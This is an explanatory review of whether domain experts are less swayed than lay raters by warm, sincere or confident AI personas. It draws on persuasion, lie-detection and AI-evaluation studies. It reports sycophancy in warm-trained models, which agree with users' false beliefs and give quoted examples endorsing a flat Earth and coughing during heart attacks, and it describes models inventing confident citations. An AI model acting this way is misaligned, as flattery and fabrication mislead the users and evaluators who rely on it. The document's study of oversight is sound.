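# Whether domain expertise protects evaluators from warm, sincere or confident AI personas

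## What it would mean for expertise to protect an evaluator

AI systems write medical advice, legal drafts and computer code. An evaluator is anyone who rates, compares, checks or acts on such output. Some evaluators are lay raters, who have no training in the subject. Others are domain experts, such as clinicians who read medical answers or programmers who read code. All of them encounter the output through a persona, the character an AI presents through its name, tone and way of addressing the user. How an answer sounds can sway an evaluator's judgement of whether it is right.

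The claim that expertise protects evaluators can mean that experts make fewer errors than lay people, or that a pleasant or assured manner sways them less. People often conflate the two, but experts could make fewer errors and still be swayed by manner as much as lay people are.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax, but a model with a warmer persona may not. The Oxford Internet Institute's web page about its research, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives an example in which the warm model calls coughing "an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack". A layperson may well believe this reply because it is friendly, fluent and shows no doubt. A cardiologist rejects it because she knows that coughing does not open a blocked artery.

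When an evaluator rejects a friendly AI's wrong claim about cardiology, she shows that she knows cardiology, but the friendliness may still have influenced her. To find out, someone would have to give her wrong claims in both flat and warm tones, preferably on points where she is less sure of herself, and see whether she accepted the warm ones more often.

### Cues and kinds of expertise

A warmth cue is friendliness, empathy, praise or care in the wording or voice of an output. Experimenters create these cues in different ways, so a result about one kind, such as emojis, may not carry over to another, such as empathy. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave their warm assistant emojis and a fixed greeting that praised the user's question, and kept the arguments the same. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*,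 the Nature paper behind the heart attack example, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define warmth as the degree to which outputs lead users to infer positive intent. They produced it with expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns, informal wording and validating language.

A sincerity cue is a sign that the speaker means what they say, such as an apology, an admission or a statement of feeling. People often give something up when they show these signs, which is a reason to give the signs weight, but a language model can produce them in any sentence without giving anything up.

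Confidence cues are assertive wording, fluency, citations and other signs of authority that do not themselves show the answer is right. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025) used an "authoritative" tone, defined as confident, assertive, persuasive and commanding. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes citations, structured responses and a confident tone as mimicry of experts, and notes that models produce invented facts in the same fluent language as true ones. Confident wording is therefore a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Evaluators would have good reason to rely on it if models sounded sure only when they were right.

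One sentence can carry several cues. In an illustration from the Nature paper, a warm model tells a sad user "I'm so sorry to hear you're feeling that way!" and then agrees, without hedging, that the Earth is flat. The sympathy is a warmth cue and, because it states a feeling, also a sincerity cue.

Expertise also needs to be divided into three kinds. Subject knowledge comes from professional training, and it lets a cardiologist check a claim about the heart from memory. Task expertise is skill at the specific judgement being made. A radiologist and an internist both know medicine, but the radiologist reads X-rays all day, so the internist would find it much harder to spot a wrong AI reading of an X-ray. The third kind is training in finding AI failures, which red-teamers have. Companies hire or train them to make an AI system fail so that its faults come to light. A red-teamer may know that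 chatbots invent citations and flatter their users, but know no cardiology. Such a person might distrust the friendly reply about coughing and still be unable to tell whether it is wrong, while the cardiologist can dismiss it without ever having thought about how chatbots fail.

### Why manner can mislead

An evaluator who took warmth as a mild sign of quality would do little harm if warm answers were as accurate as others. To test whether they are, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, and told it to preserve the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on questions with checkable answers.

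The warm versions gave more wrong answers, by 7.43 percentage points on average. This regression average is more cautious than the range of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. The increase was 8.6 points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy claims and 4.9 on trivia. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as adding "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users' mistakes sycophancy. The warm versions scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, apart from the smallest model on general knowledge, so someone who checked those scores would have had little warning of the extra errors.

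To test whether warmth or retraining itself caused the damage, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. The changes in error rate ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, which suggests that warmth was the cause. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on a larger sample from the same public collection and added a control that Ibrahim and colleagues lacked, which was training on the original replies without rewriting them. This did about as much damage as warm training. On a test of common falsehoods, both lowered the Llama model's score by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to the mismatch between chatty training data and factual tests.

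Both groups may be right about their own models. The cold control ran on larger models, and Shi and colleagues trained only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which may lose skills more easily in retraining. Their data are also weak evidence that warmth does some harm by itself. When they used training material that matched the tests, most of the losses disappeared, but warm training still lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty by 0.09 to 0.23. Every model scored better on that test when its training varied the tone to suit the subject.

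For an evaluator, the dispute about causes matters less than the fact that a warm tone doesn't reliably indicate either accuracy or error. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared agreeable and disagreeable personas in 13 open-weight models and found that agreeableness strongly raised sycophancy in some but had no effect or the opposite effect in others. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found them often sycophantic and rarely cold. Instructing the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven also failed significantly more often to give users the validation their situation called for. A rule of thumb such as "the friendly ones are wrong" would therefore not hold across models or system prompts.

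### The test for protection

The cue effect is the change in an evaluator's judgement when only the manner of an output changes. Protection is a smaller cue effect in experts than in lay raters. To measure it, an experimenter needs four groups of judgements: lay raters and experts, each with the same content in a neutral and a warm version. The quantity of interest is a difference of differences:

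protection = (lay, warm − lay, neutral) − (expert, warm − expert, neutral)

The numbers below are invented. They give the share of wrong answers that each group accepts.

| | Neutral | Warm | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Experts | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

The experts err less in both columns. A study that showed everybody only the warm version would report error rates of 60% for lay raters and 40% for experts, and could easily describe expertise as a safeguard. Yet warmth raises the error rate by 20 points in both groups, so the difference of differences is zero and expertise gives no protection against warmth. If the experts' error rate had risen only from 20% to 25%, the protection would have been 15 points.

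When experts rarely accept wrong answers to begin with, a small rise in percentage points can make them look protected even if warmth multiplies their odds of accepting one as much as it does for lay raters. Suppose warmth multiplies everyone's odds by 2.25. Lay raters then go from 40% to 60%, as in the table, while experts who accept only 2% of neutral wrong answers go to 4.4%. The rise is 20 percentage points for lay raters and only 2.4 for experts. Measured by odds, the experts in the table are affected slightly more than the lay raters, since their odds rise by a factor of about 2.7. The remedy is to use questions that experts sometimes get wrong, so the coughing question would be a bad choice for cardiologists.

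### Why blanket distrust does not count

An expert who rejected everything an AI produced would have a cue effect of zero, which is a perfect score on the test above, but she would also reject every correct answer. A fair test therefore has to include correct answers as well as wrong ones.

Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, gives the standard way to do this. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI. Let H be the rate at which an evaluator accepts right answers and F the rate at which the same evaluator accepts wrong ones. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

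d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d', measures how well the evaluator tells right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the evaluator needs to accept an answer. A negative c means the evaluator leans towards accepting answers, and a positive c means the evaluator leans towards rejecting them.

In another invented example, an evaluator accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones when the answers are neutral, and 90% and 60% when they are warm. Sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, barely changes, from 1.10 to 1.03. The criterion falls from −0.29 to −0.77, meaning the evaluator is more willing to accept both. If the evaluator then overcorrects and accepts only 14% of wrong answers, they will accept only half of the right ones at a sensitivity of 1.10. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026),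 on tests of how well people check AI work, describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

Excessive suspicion of AI is common. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, including some by dermatologists and colonoscopy specialists. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time.

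Training can make people more suspicious instead of more skilled. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had people role-play for about 15 minutes as a language model in training. Afterwards AI persuaded them less often in both ethical and unethical scenarios, which looks more like general suspicion than better judgment. But *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports a brief lesson that helped people spot fake images without making them doubt real ones. An earlier course it discusses made people more likely to call any image synthetic, probably because the practice material contained no real images. Red-teamers might become too suspicious in the same way, since they spend their working time on failures.

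Knowledge can also be related to sensitivity without being related to the criterion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no help and others had an AI that was right 70% of the time. Explicit recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on the format, and had no significant effect on sensitivity. People with more task knowledge had higher sensitivity, but their criterion did not differ. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, which goes further than the data. The participants were lay people from an online panel, and the AI had no persona. Also, finding that knowledge did not predict the criterion is weaker evidence than a difference of differences showing that recommendations shifted it equally in both groups.

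### Automation bias

Those recommendations influenced people without any charm, and much of the research on experts and AI concerns that kind of influence. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on research in aviation and monitoring tasks to describe two forms. In the first, users overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and in the second, they act on its wrong advice. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are for the result. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study in computational pathology, sets out a strict measure of the second form. Goddard and colleagues proposed this measure in 2012, and it counts only the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then changed their answer to follow a wrong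 output.

Even a coloured box on a scan, which has no warmth or sincerity, can cause automation bias. Researchers detect this bias by comparing judgments made with wrong advice to judgments made with no advice, and detect a cue effect by comparing responses to the same wrong advice delivered in different manners. An expert could resist a bare label but yield to a gracious explanation, or the reverse.

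*AI Knows Best?* (2025) is an example of the first comparison. It gave wrong AI suggestions about tutoring decisions to tutors and to lay participants recruited through Prolific. The suggestions led people into errors that a group without AI made less often, and on average the lay participants followed them more than the tutors did. Without AI, tutors and lay participants did not differ significantly. This suggests that experience gave the tutors some protection against wrong advice, but finding a significant gap with AI and a non-significant one without it does not test whether the two gaps differ. When the AI gave only written reasoning, the tutors' advantage was no longer significant. The study did not vary the AI's manner, so it does not show whether a warmer or more confident voice would have narrowed the gap further.

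### How to read studies that measure part of the design

Few studies fill all four cells of the table, and fewer do so with both right and wrong answers. Many compare experts with lay people but keep the AI's manner fixed, so they show who errs less but not the cue effect in either group. Others vary the manner but recruit no experts. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang tested 407 participants, with no expert group, in a scenario where neither side of the argument was correct. Warmth on its own made the assistant less persuasive and had no detectable effect on whether people followed the advice. Okoso, Yang and Baba recorded their participants' age, gender and personality, and found that tone influenced older users more, but did not sort people by expertise. Experiments like these can show whether there is a cue effect for expertise to reduce. The warmth result shows that the effect need not run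 in the direction people worry about.

Many experiments present only wrong answers, or report results only for those. They measure how often evaluators accept wrong answers (F) but not how often they accept right ones (H), so they can't show whether an evaluator is discerning or just rejects most answers. For example, lay readers' trust in inaccurate medical answers is hard to interpret without their trust in accurate ones. Studies that record both how often people adopt right advice and how often they resist wrong advice come closer to measuring discernment. But they often include few wrong answers, and an evaluator who rejects all of them has an F of zero, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total, so none accepted out of five becomes 0.5 out of 6, or 8%. A sensitivity score based on only five wrong answers therefore depends a good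 deal on the correction.

Estimating protection also requires a large sample, because a difference of differences combines the sampling error of all four cells. With the invented acceptance rates in the table and 200 independent judgements in each cell, the 95% margin of error on the protection figure is about 13 points either way. A study of that size could find no significant difference between experts and lay raters even if warmth moved the experts 20 points and the lay raters 30, or the reverse.

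## Experiments on experts judging human speakers and texts

For decades before chatbots existed, psychologists ran experiments that varied the manner of speakers and texts, and some recruited experts as well as lay people. Their work includes a theory of when knowledge should reduce a cue effect, and a few experiments that come close to the four-cell test.

### What persuasion theory predicts

Most research on persuasion since the 1980s starts from either Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model or the heuristic-systematic model, which Chaiken (1980) introduced. Both hold that a message can persuade people in two ways (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999). People can work through the arguments and accept the conclusion if the arguments hold up, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route and Chaiken calls systematic processing. Or they can go by something easier to judge,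 such as the speaker's job title, likeability or air of certainty. Petty and Cacioppo call this the peripheral route. Chaiken calls it heuristic processing, in which a person applies a rule of thumb such as "experts are usually right". On Chaiken's account, such a rule can lead someone to accept a conclusion without changing what they think of the arguments for it.

Evaluating arguments carefully takes both ability and motivation. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) showed the role of motivation. Students heard a recorded case for requiring everyone to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some were told that the exam might begin the next year, and others that it was ten years away. The arguments were either strong or weak, and supposedly came from either a commission led by a Princeton professor or a class at a local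 high school. Students who thought they might have to take the exam were swayed mainly by the quality of the arguments, while the others were swayed mainly by the source. The researchers assigned the dates at random, so the two groups should have been equally able to follow the arguments, even though they differed in how much the exam mattered to them.

Knowledge makes people able to evaluate a message carefully, but it doesn't motivate them to do so. A cardiologist with forty AI-drafted replies to approve before she goes home could check each one but may not bother. Both models predict that a friendly or assured tone will then sway her much as it would a layperson. People also differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, and professional training doesn't guarantee a high level of it.

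A source's reputation can sway even careful readers when the evidence is ambiguous. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) had people read about a new telephone answering machine. The text supposedly came from either a respected consumer magazine or a shop's sales leaflet, and its case for the machine was clearly strong, clearly weak or ambiguous. The experimenters made the task seem important to some readers and trivial to others. Readers who thought the task trivial judged the machine by the source alone. When the task seemed important and a clear text contradicted the source's reputation, readers relied on the text. But when the task seemed important and the text was ambiguous, the source again affected their judgement, partly because the same mixed facts prompted more favourable thoughts when they seemed to come from the magazine.

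Professionals often have to judge ambiguous evidence. A physician who reads a confident AI assessment of an unclear case may think hard about it and still interpret ambiguous findings to fit the assessment. Her knowledge may even make this easier by giving her more ways to explain away findings that don't fit. *Biased Systematic Processing* (2016) cites research on political reasoning in which well-informed citizens looked for evidence that confirmed their views and criticised any that contradicted them.

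The two models therefore predict that expertise will reduce the cue effect when the content is in the expert's own field, the evidence is clear and the expert has a reason to look closely. If any of these conditions fails, expertise should help much less.

### The Doctor Fox lecture

The best-known experiment on how charm affects educated listeners tested people outside their own field. For *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to speak as "Dr. Myron L. Fox" on mathematical game theory and its application to the education of physicians. Merritt (2008) writes in *Bias, the Brain, and Student Evaluations of Teaching* that they coached him to fill the talk with double talk, invented words and contradictions, and to deliver it with humour and warmth. The 55 listeners included psychiatrists, psychologists and educators. One audience saw him live and two watched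 a recording. Their ratings were overwhelmingly positive, and their written comments praised his "analysis of subject" as well as his "warm manner". According to Knight (1977), in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, no listener recognised the lecture as a hoax.

This study can't show that charm fools experts, though people often cite it as proof. The listeners were experts in mental health and education, so they were lay raters on game theory. Nobody heard the same nonsense in a flat voice, so the effect of the speaker's charm can't be calculated. Many of the yes-or-no questions were about delivery, such as whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject, and a listener who noticed that the content was empty could still have honestly answered yes.

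In *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, Ware and Williams (1974) added the missing comparison by having the same actor record six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. He gave one lively, friendly lecture and one dull lecture at each of three levels of content: 26, 14 and 4 teaching points. Each of 207 students, nearly all undergraduates, watched one lecture, rated it and took a 26-question multiple-choice test.

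| Teaching points | Rating, lively | Rating, dull | Cue effect on rating | Test score, lively | Test score, dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 58.0 | 48.7 | 9.3 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 14 | 59.1 | 35.5 | 23.6 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 53.9 | 34.4 | 19.5 | 9.5 | 8.4 |

The lively manner raised ratings most for the two thinner lectures. When the delivery was dull, students rated the fullest lecture 13 to 14 points above the others. When it was lively, the three lectures got similar ratings, with no significant differences. The lively delivery therefore made ratings less informative about content, which is closer to a loss of sensitivity than to a more lenient criterion. But the students had some reason to value liveliness, because at every level of content those who saw the lively version scored higher on the test. They may have learned more or just tried harder on the test.

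Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several samples of students and tested other explanations for the high ratings. They reversed the wording of the questions to detect people who agree with anything, and they dropped the introduction of Fox as a world authority. Neither change lowered the ratings. Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, reports that Peer and Babad also showed the film to graduate students who had already studied game theory, and that these students rated Fox favourably too. When asked whether they had learned anything from the lecture, a question the original study left out, almost all the listeners said no.

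Peer and Babad conclude that listeners enjoyed Fox without being fooled. That seems right for their students but is less clear for the professionals in the original study, some of whom had praised the analysis. FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists only Peer and Babad's repeat of the study.

The result also matters for how researchers collect ratings from experts. The students who had studied game theory were presumably more likely than most to notice that the talk was nonsense, yet their general ratings didn't show it. Clinicians who give a charming AI answer a high mark for overall quality may still know that its content is poor. Asking them about the content itself would better test whether the charm had misled them.

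### Experts reading inside their own field

Weisberg and colleagues came closer to testing whether expertise protects evaluators in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). They wrote short explanations of 18 psychological findings. The good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and the bad ones only restated it. Some explanations of each kind also included a phrase about the brain that explained nothing.

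One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. The added phrase was a confidence cue that cited brain scans to attribute the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobe.

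Weisberg and colleagues had 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts rate how satisfying the explanations were. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. According to the summary in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), adding neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations among novices and students but not among experts. The experts also found good explanations less satisfying with the added neuroscience than without it. The students were tested at both the start and the end of their course, and a term of neuroscience made no detectable difference.

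These were three separate experiments, and they didn't all have the same design. As with the tutors in *AI Knows Best?*, the pattern suggests that expertise protects evaluators, but nobody directly tested whether the effect differed between experts and non-experts.

Väth and colleagues tested whether expertise reduces the effect of irrelevant neuroscience on people's ratings of explanations. They recruited 430 people online and sorted them into six levels of expertise, from people without a high-school diploma to postdocs, lecturers and professors in neuroscience and related fields. Each person rated up to four explanations, one of each type. Expertise was protective in the strict sense, because the irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise (p < 0.001 for the interaction).

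Väth and colleagues also predicted that experts would be better at telling good explanations from bad ones, but found no significant evidence of this. People at every level of expertise rated good explanations only slightly higher than bad ones. The experts were therefore less swayed by the cue but not measurably more accurate.

I would not rely too heavily on the size of this effect, since the top two levels included only 84 people and the team had hoped for 1,000 participants in total.

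Part of the trend may also reflect general education, because a person could move from the bottom level of the scale to the fourth by taking a science degree without learning any neuroscience.

The same team ran a simpler version of the experiment for years in a course for biology and biochemistry undergraduates, and the results somewhat support that reading. The students rated explanations of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Across 887 students, adding talk of brains lowered the rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the rating of the bad one, from −0.04 to 0.07. These students weren't neuroscientists, yet many seem to have treated the addition as a flaw. The results come from one item and varied a good deal from year to year.

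Protection is harder to measure when a cue lowers experts' ratings instead of raising them. If jargon raises lay ratings by one point and lowers expert ratings by one point, the formula for protection gives two points, even though the jargon shifted both groups' ratings by the same amount. Experts have some reason to mark down an explanation for irrelevant neuroscience, which is a real defect, but marking down a correct answer for its kind tone would be an error.

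Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments and 13,800 participants, which found that neuroscience had a mild but highly significant influence on lay people's ratings. Brain images seem to matter less than people once thought. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* found little evidence that they are unusually persuasive. Length may matter somewhat. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* found in a study of 322 people that longer explanations satisfied readers more, though Väth and colleagues point to several studies in which length alone didn't account for the appeal of neuroscience.

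### Where protection stops

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics into social science and came to suspect that his new colleagues were too easily impressed by equations. He tested this in *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) on 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees, mostly master's. Each read two real abstracts, one on food sharing among foragers and one on the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an added sentence containing an equation that came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either context.

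The table gives the average advantage of the abstract with the equation. The 95% intervals follow from the means and standard deviations that Eriksson reports.

| Field of degree | People | Advantage from the equation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
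| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

The effect differed significantly between fields (p = 0.006). Eriksson reports no effect among people with medical degrees, but the sample included only 16 of them, so the data can't rule out an effect as large as the one in social science.

Both abstracts were social science, so the people closest to the subject were in the group that the equation impressed. Mathematicians, scientists and engineers, who presumably knew less about foragers or prisons, were not impressed. If training explains the difference, their knowledge of mathematics, which the equation imitated, protected them. General experience with research didn't help. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson cautions that the experiment didn't test the mechanism and that something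 other than mathematical training might separate the groups.

Kruglanski and Thompson's own theory may explain this. They argue that persuasion involves one process instead of two, in which people treat both cues and arguments as evidence and weigh them by how relevant they seem. A neuroscientist can recognize an irrelevant mention of the frontal lobe in an explanation, and a mathematician can recognize an irrelevant equation. A sociologist who can't follow the equation has to guess whether it is relevant, and equations in published research usually are.

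This evidence suggests that expertise protects evaluators only within their own field, which can be narrow. The psychiatrists who heard Doctor Fox were highly educated, and his talk was about educating physicians, but they didn't know game theory. In 1996 the editors of the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published a deliberately nonsensical article by the physicist Alan Sokal, full of physics they weren't qualified to check. Even within medicine, most physicians lack a radiologist's skill at reading chest X-rays.

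Experts may not reliably notice when they reach the limits of their knowledge. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning asked 100 people to rate their general knowledge of personal finance and then their familiarity with 15 financial terms. Three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit", were made up. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more familiarity they claimed with the made-up terms. In a further study, this held after the researchers controlled for people's actual knowledge. Warning people that some terms were fictitious didn't remove the pattern.

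To find out whether feeling knowledgeable causes overclaiming, the same researchers gave some people an easy geography quiz, some a hard one, and some none. The easy quiz made people feel more knowledgeable, and they then claimed to know more American places that don't exist.

These experiments don't measure whether expertise protects evaluators, because the participants weren't professionals and nobody varied the manner of a message. They do identify a way expertise could backfire. A tax lawyer who reads about a plausible but invented doctrine in an AI draft may feel that she has come across it before because she feels she knows tax law well. Her actual knowledge should help her notice that the doctrine is invented, but her confidence in that knowledge may make her less likely to notice.

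### Judging whether a speaker means it

Jargon and equations are confidence cues, and someone who knows the subject can see that they add nothing. Sincerity cues are harder for an expert to assess. A cardiologist's training helps her check a claim about arteries but not judge whether an apology is heartfelt.

The nearest body of evidence is research on lie detection, in which people watch, hear or read statements and judge which are honest. Bond and DePaulo pooled the results of more than 24,000 judges in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006). On average, people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 61% of true statements and 47% of lies, which means they believed 53% of the lies. In signal detection theory, these rates give a sensitivity of only about 0.2, meaning that people barely distinguished truths from lies, and a criterion of about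 −0.18, meaning that they leaned towards belief.

People whose work involves catching liars, such as police officers, detect lies little better than other people do. Bond and DePaulo found no advantage for these professionals in studies that tested both groups. Aamodt and Custer reached the same conclusion in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (2006), a meta-analysis in which students averaged about 54% accuracy and professionals between 55% and 56%. Neither experience nor confidence predicted accuracy to any useful degree.

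Experience may instead change the threshold for calling a statement deceptive. In *"He's Guilty!"* (2002), Meissner and Kassin reanalysed earlier studies with signal detection theory and found that investigators and people trained in lie detection were no better than novices at telling truth from lies, but were more inclined to call a statement deceptive. This general distrust would look like skill if every statement in a set were a lie.

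Critics object that students lying about trivial matters in a laboratory are a poor test of police work. O'Sullivan and colleagues, in *Police Lie Detection Accuracy* (2009), compared studies of high-stakes and low-stakes lies. Police groups averaged about 67% accuracy when the stakes were high and 55% when they were low. This suggests that low-stakes studies underestimate how well police detect lies, but it doesn't show that police outperform lay people on the same high-stakes lies.

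Hauch and colleagues pooled 30 studies in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (2016) and found that training produced a small to moderate gain overall. Trainees got better at identifying lies but not truths, which suggests that some of the gain came from increased suspicion. Courses that taught people to examine the content of a statement worked better than courses on gestures or tone of voice.

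Demeanour may reveal little about whether someone is lying. DePaulo and colleagues reviewed 158 possible signs of lying in *Cues to Deception* (2003) and found that most had a weak connection with lying or none. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), argue that people develop trustworthy intuitions only where reliable cues exist and they have a chance to learn them. Police work often lacks both, since an officer may never find out that a convincing witness lied.

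Experts may judge better when they can question the speaker. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information Rather Than Passive Behavioral Observation* (2014), Levine and colleagues had experts interview students who had been free to cheat in a trivia game. One expert judged all 33 of his interviews correctly, and five others were right in about 98% of 89 interviews. Students who watched recordings of the first expert's interviews were right 79% of the time. The experts' skill lay largely in asking questions that drew out revealing answers, which novices could then use too.

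This also shows that subject knowledge can help detect dishonesty when a statement has content to check. A physician may catch a patient who is faking an illness because the symptoms don't fit together, and an accountant may catch a lie about a company's profits. Experts have no advantage when a statement offers nothing to check. If a colleague says "I went over these figures twice and I'm still worried about one of them", an accountant can examine the figures, but her training doesn't help her judge whether the colleague went over them or is worried.

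### What carries over to AI

In the neuroscience and mathematics experiments, readers judged written text without meeting the writer. An expert reading an AI answer is in much the same position, so there is good reason to expect her to discount irrelevant technical material from her own field. The limits of her expertise may matter more with AI than with people, because a human specialist often becomes hesitant on unfamiliar topics, whereas a chatbot can move from pharmacology to statistics to billing law in equally assured prose. A pharmacologist who has confirmed that the pharmacology is right has some reason to trust the rest, but no visible sign of where she can no longer check it.

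The effect of warmth still needs direct tests, because none of these experiments varied a speaker's friendliness while comparing experts with lay people on the experts' own subject. Ware and Williams tested a lively, friendly manner on students, and combined friendliness with humour and enthusiasm. A lecturer's warmth is also directed at a whole room, while a chatbot can praise one user's question and sympathise with their bad day. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because warmth made the assistant less persuasive in the experiment by Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang.

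The lie-detection findings apply only partly to language models. They give no reason to expect that professionals have a general sense for sincerity that would work on machines. But the studies rely on knowing whether a speaker believed what they said, and researchers have no comparable record for a language model's apology. It is more practical to ask whether a model expresses doubt more often when it is wrong. An expert could learn this by checking many answers from the same model, using her subject knowledge to tell which were wrong.

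It is also unclear whether skilled questioning would work as well on a chatbot as it did on students who cheated. A student who lies has to keep a story consistent with facts the interviewer may know. A model that has invented a court case can supply a judge, a date and a summary on request. A lawyer would do better to look the case up than to ask the model for more detail, which may leave her more convinced that the case is real.

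## Experiments that vary an AI's manner and measure users' knowledge

Several experiments published in 2026 vary how a chatbot presents itself or its advice, and also record how much the participants know. They bear more directly on AI personas than the research on human speakers does, and some include friendliness, which that research hardly tested. Their main weakness is that the participants, who were students or members of online panels, rated their own expertise.

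### Is there an effect for expertise to reduce?

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, nearly all American, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had either a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, either the name "David" or a code such as "bot#156", and either a friendly, chatty style or an impersonal one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the eight combinations. After the chat, people rated how human the chatbot seemed and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation. They also rated their cognitive trust, which is confidence in an adviser's competence and reliability, and their affective trust, which is a feeling that the adviser means well.

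The friendly style raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, and the photograph raised them by 0.20. The name made no difference. None of the three cues, alone or in combination, had a significant effect on either kind of trust, so there was no detectable change in trust for knowledge to protect users from.

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, warmth made an AI assistant more or less persuasive depending on how the assistant explained things. Participants read about a fictional city that planned a flood barrier and experts who wanted to set money aside for the project's risks. The assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. The experiment measured persuasion by how far participants' confidence in the experts fell on a scale of 0 to 100. When the assistant gave plain explanations, warmth made it less persuasive by about 7 points.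 When it explained things in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies, the estimates imply that warmth made it more persuasive by about 4 points.

Even the 7-point effect is uncertain. It was smaller than the study could reliably detect, and no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the answers' length and readability. It also didn't appear in people's decisions. Of those who had first approved the experts' budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they used.

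Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested matching an AI's manner to the user. They asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with an AI, and rank the companies again. The companies were real but anonymous, and the researchers chose them so that any ranking was defensible. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had fixed in advance. For half the participants, its style matched their personality, so an extravert might get exclamation marks and emojis. The others got a flat tone. Separately, for half the participants, the AI tied the same evidence to facts about their lives, such as their occupation, age or household.

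These personal references raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35% to 59%. Matching the style had no reliable effect. Rahman and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the AI's ranking by counting how many places each company was from its position in that ranking, with a maximum of 4. People moved an average of 1.25 with the flat tone and 1.22 with the matched one.

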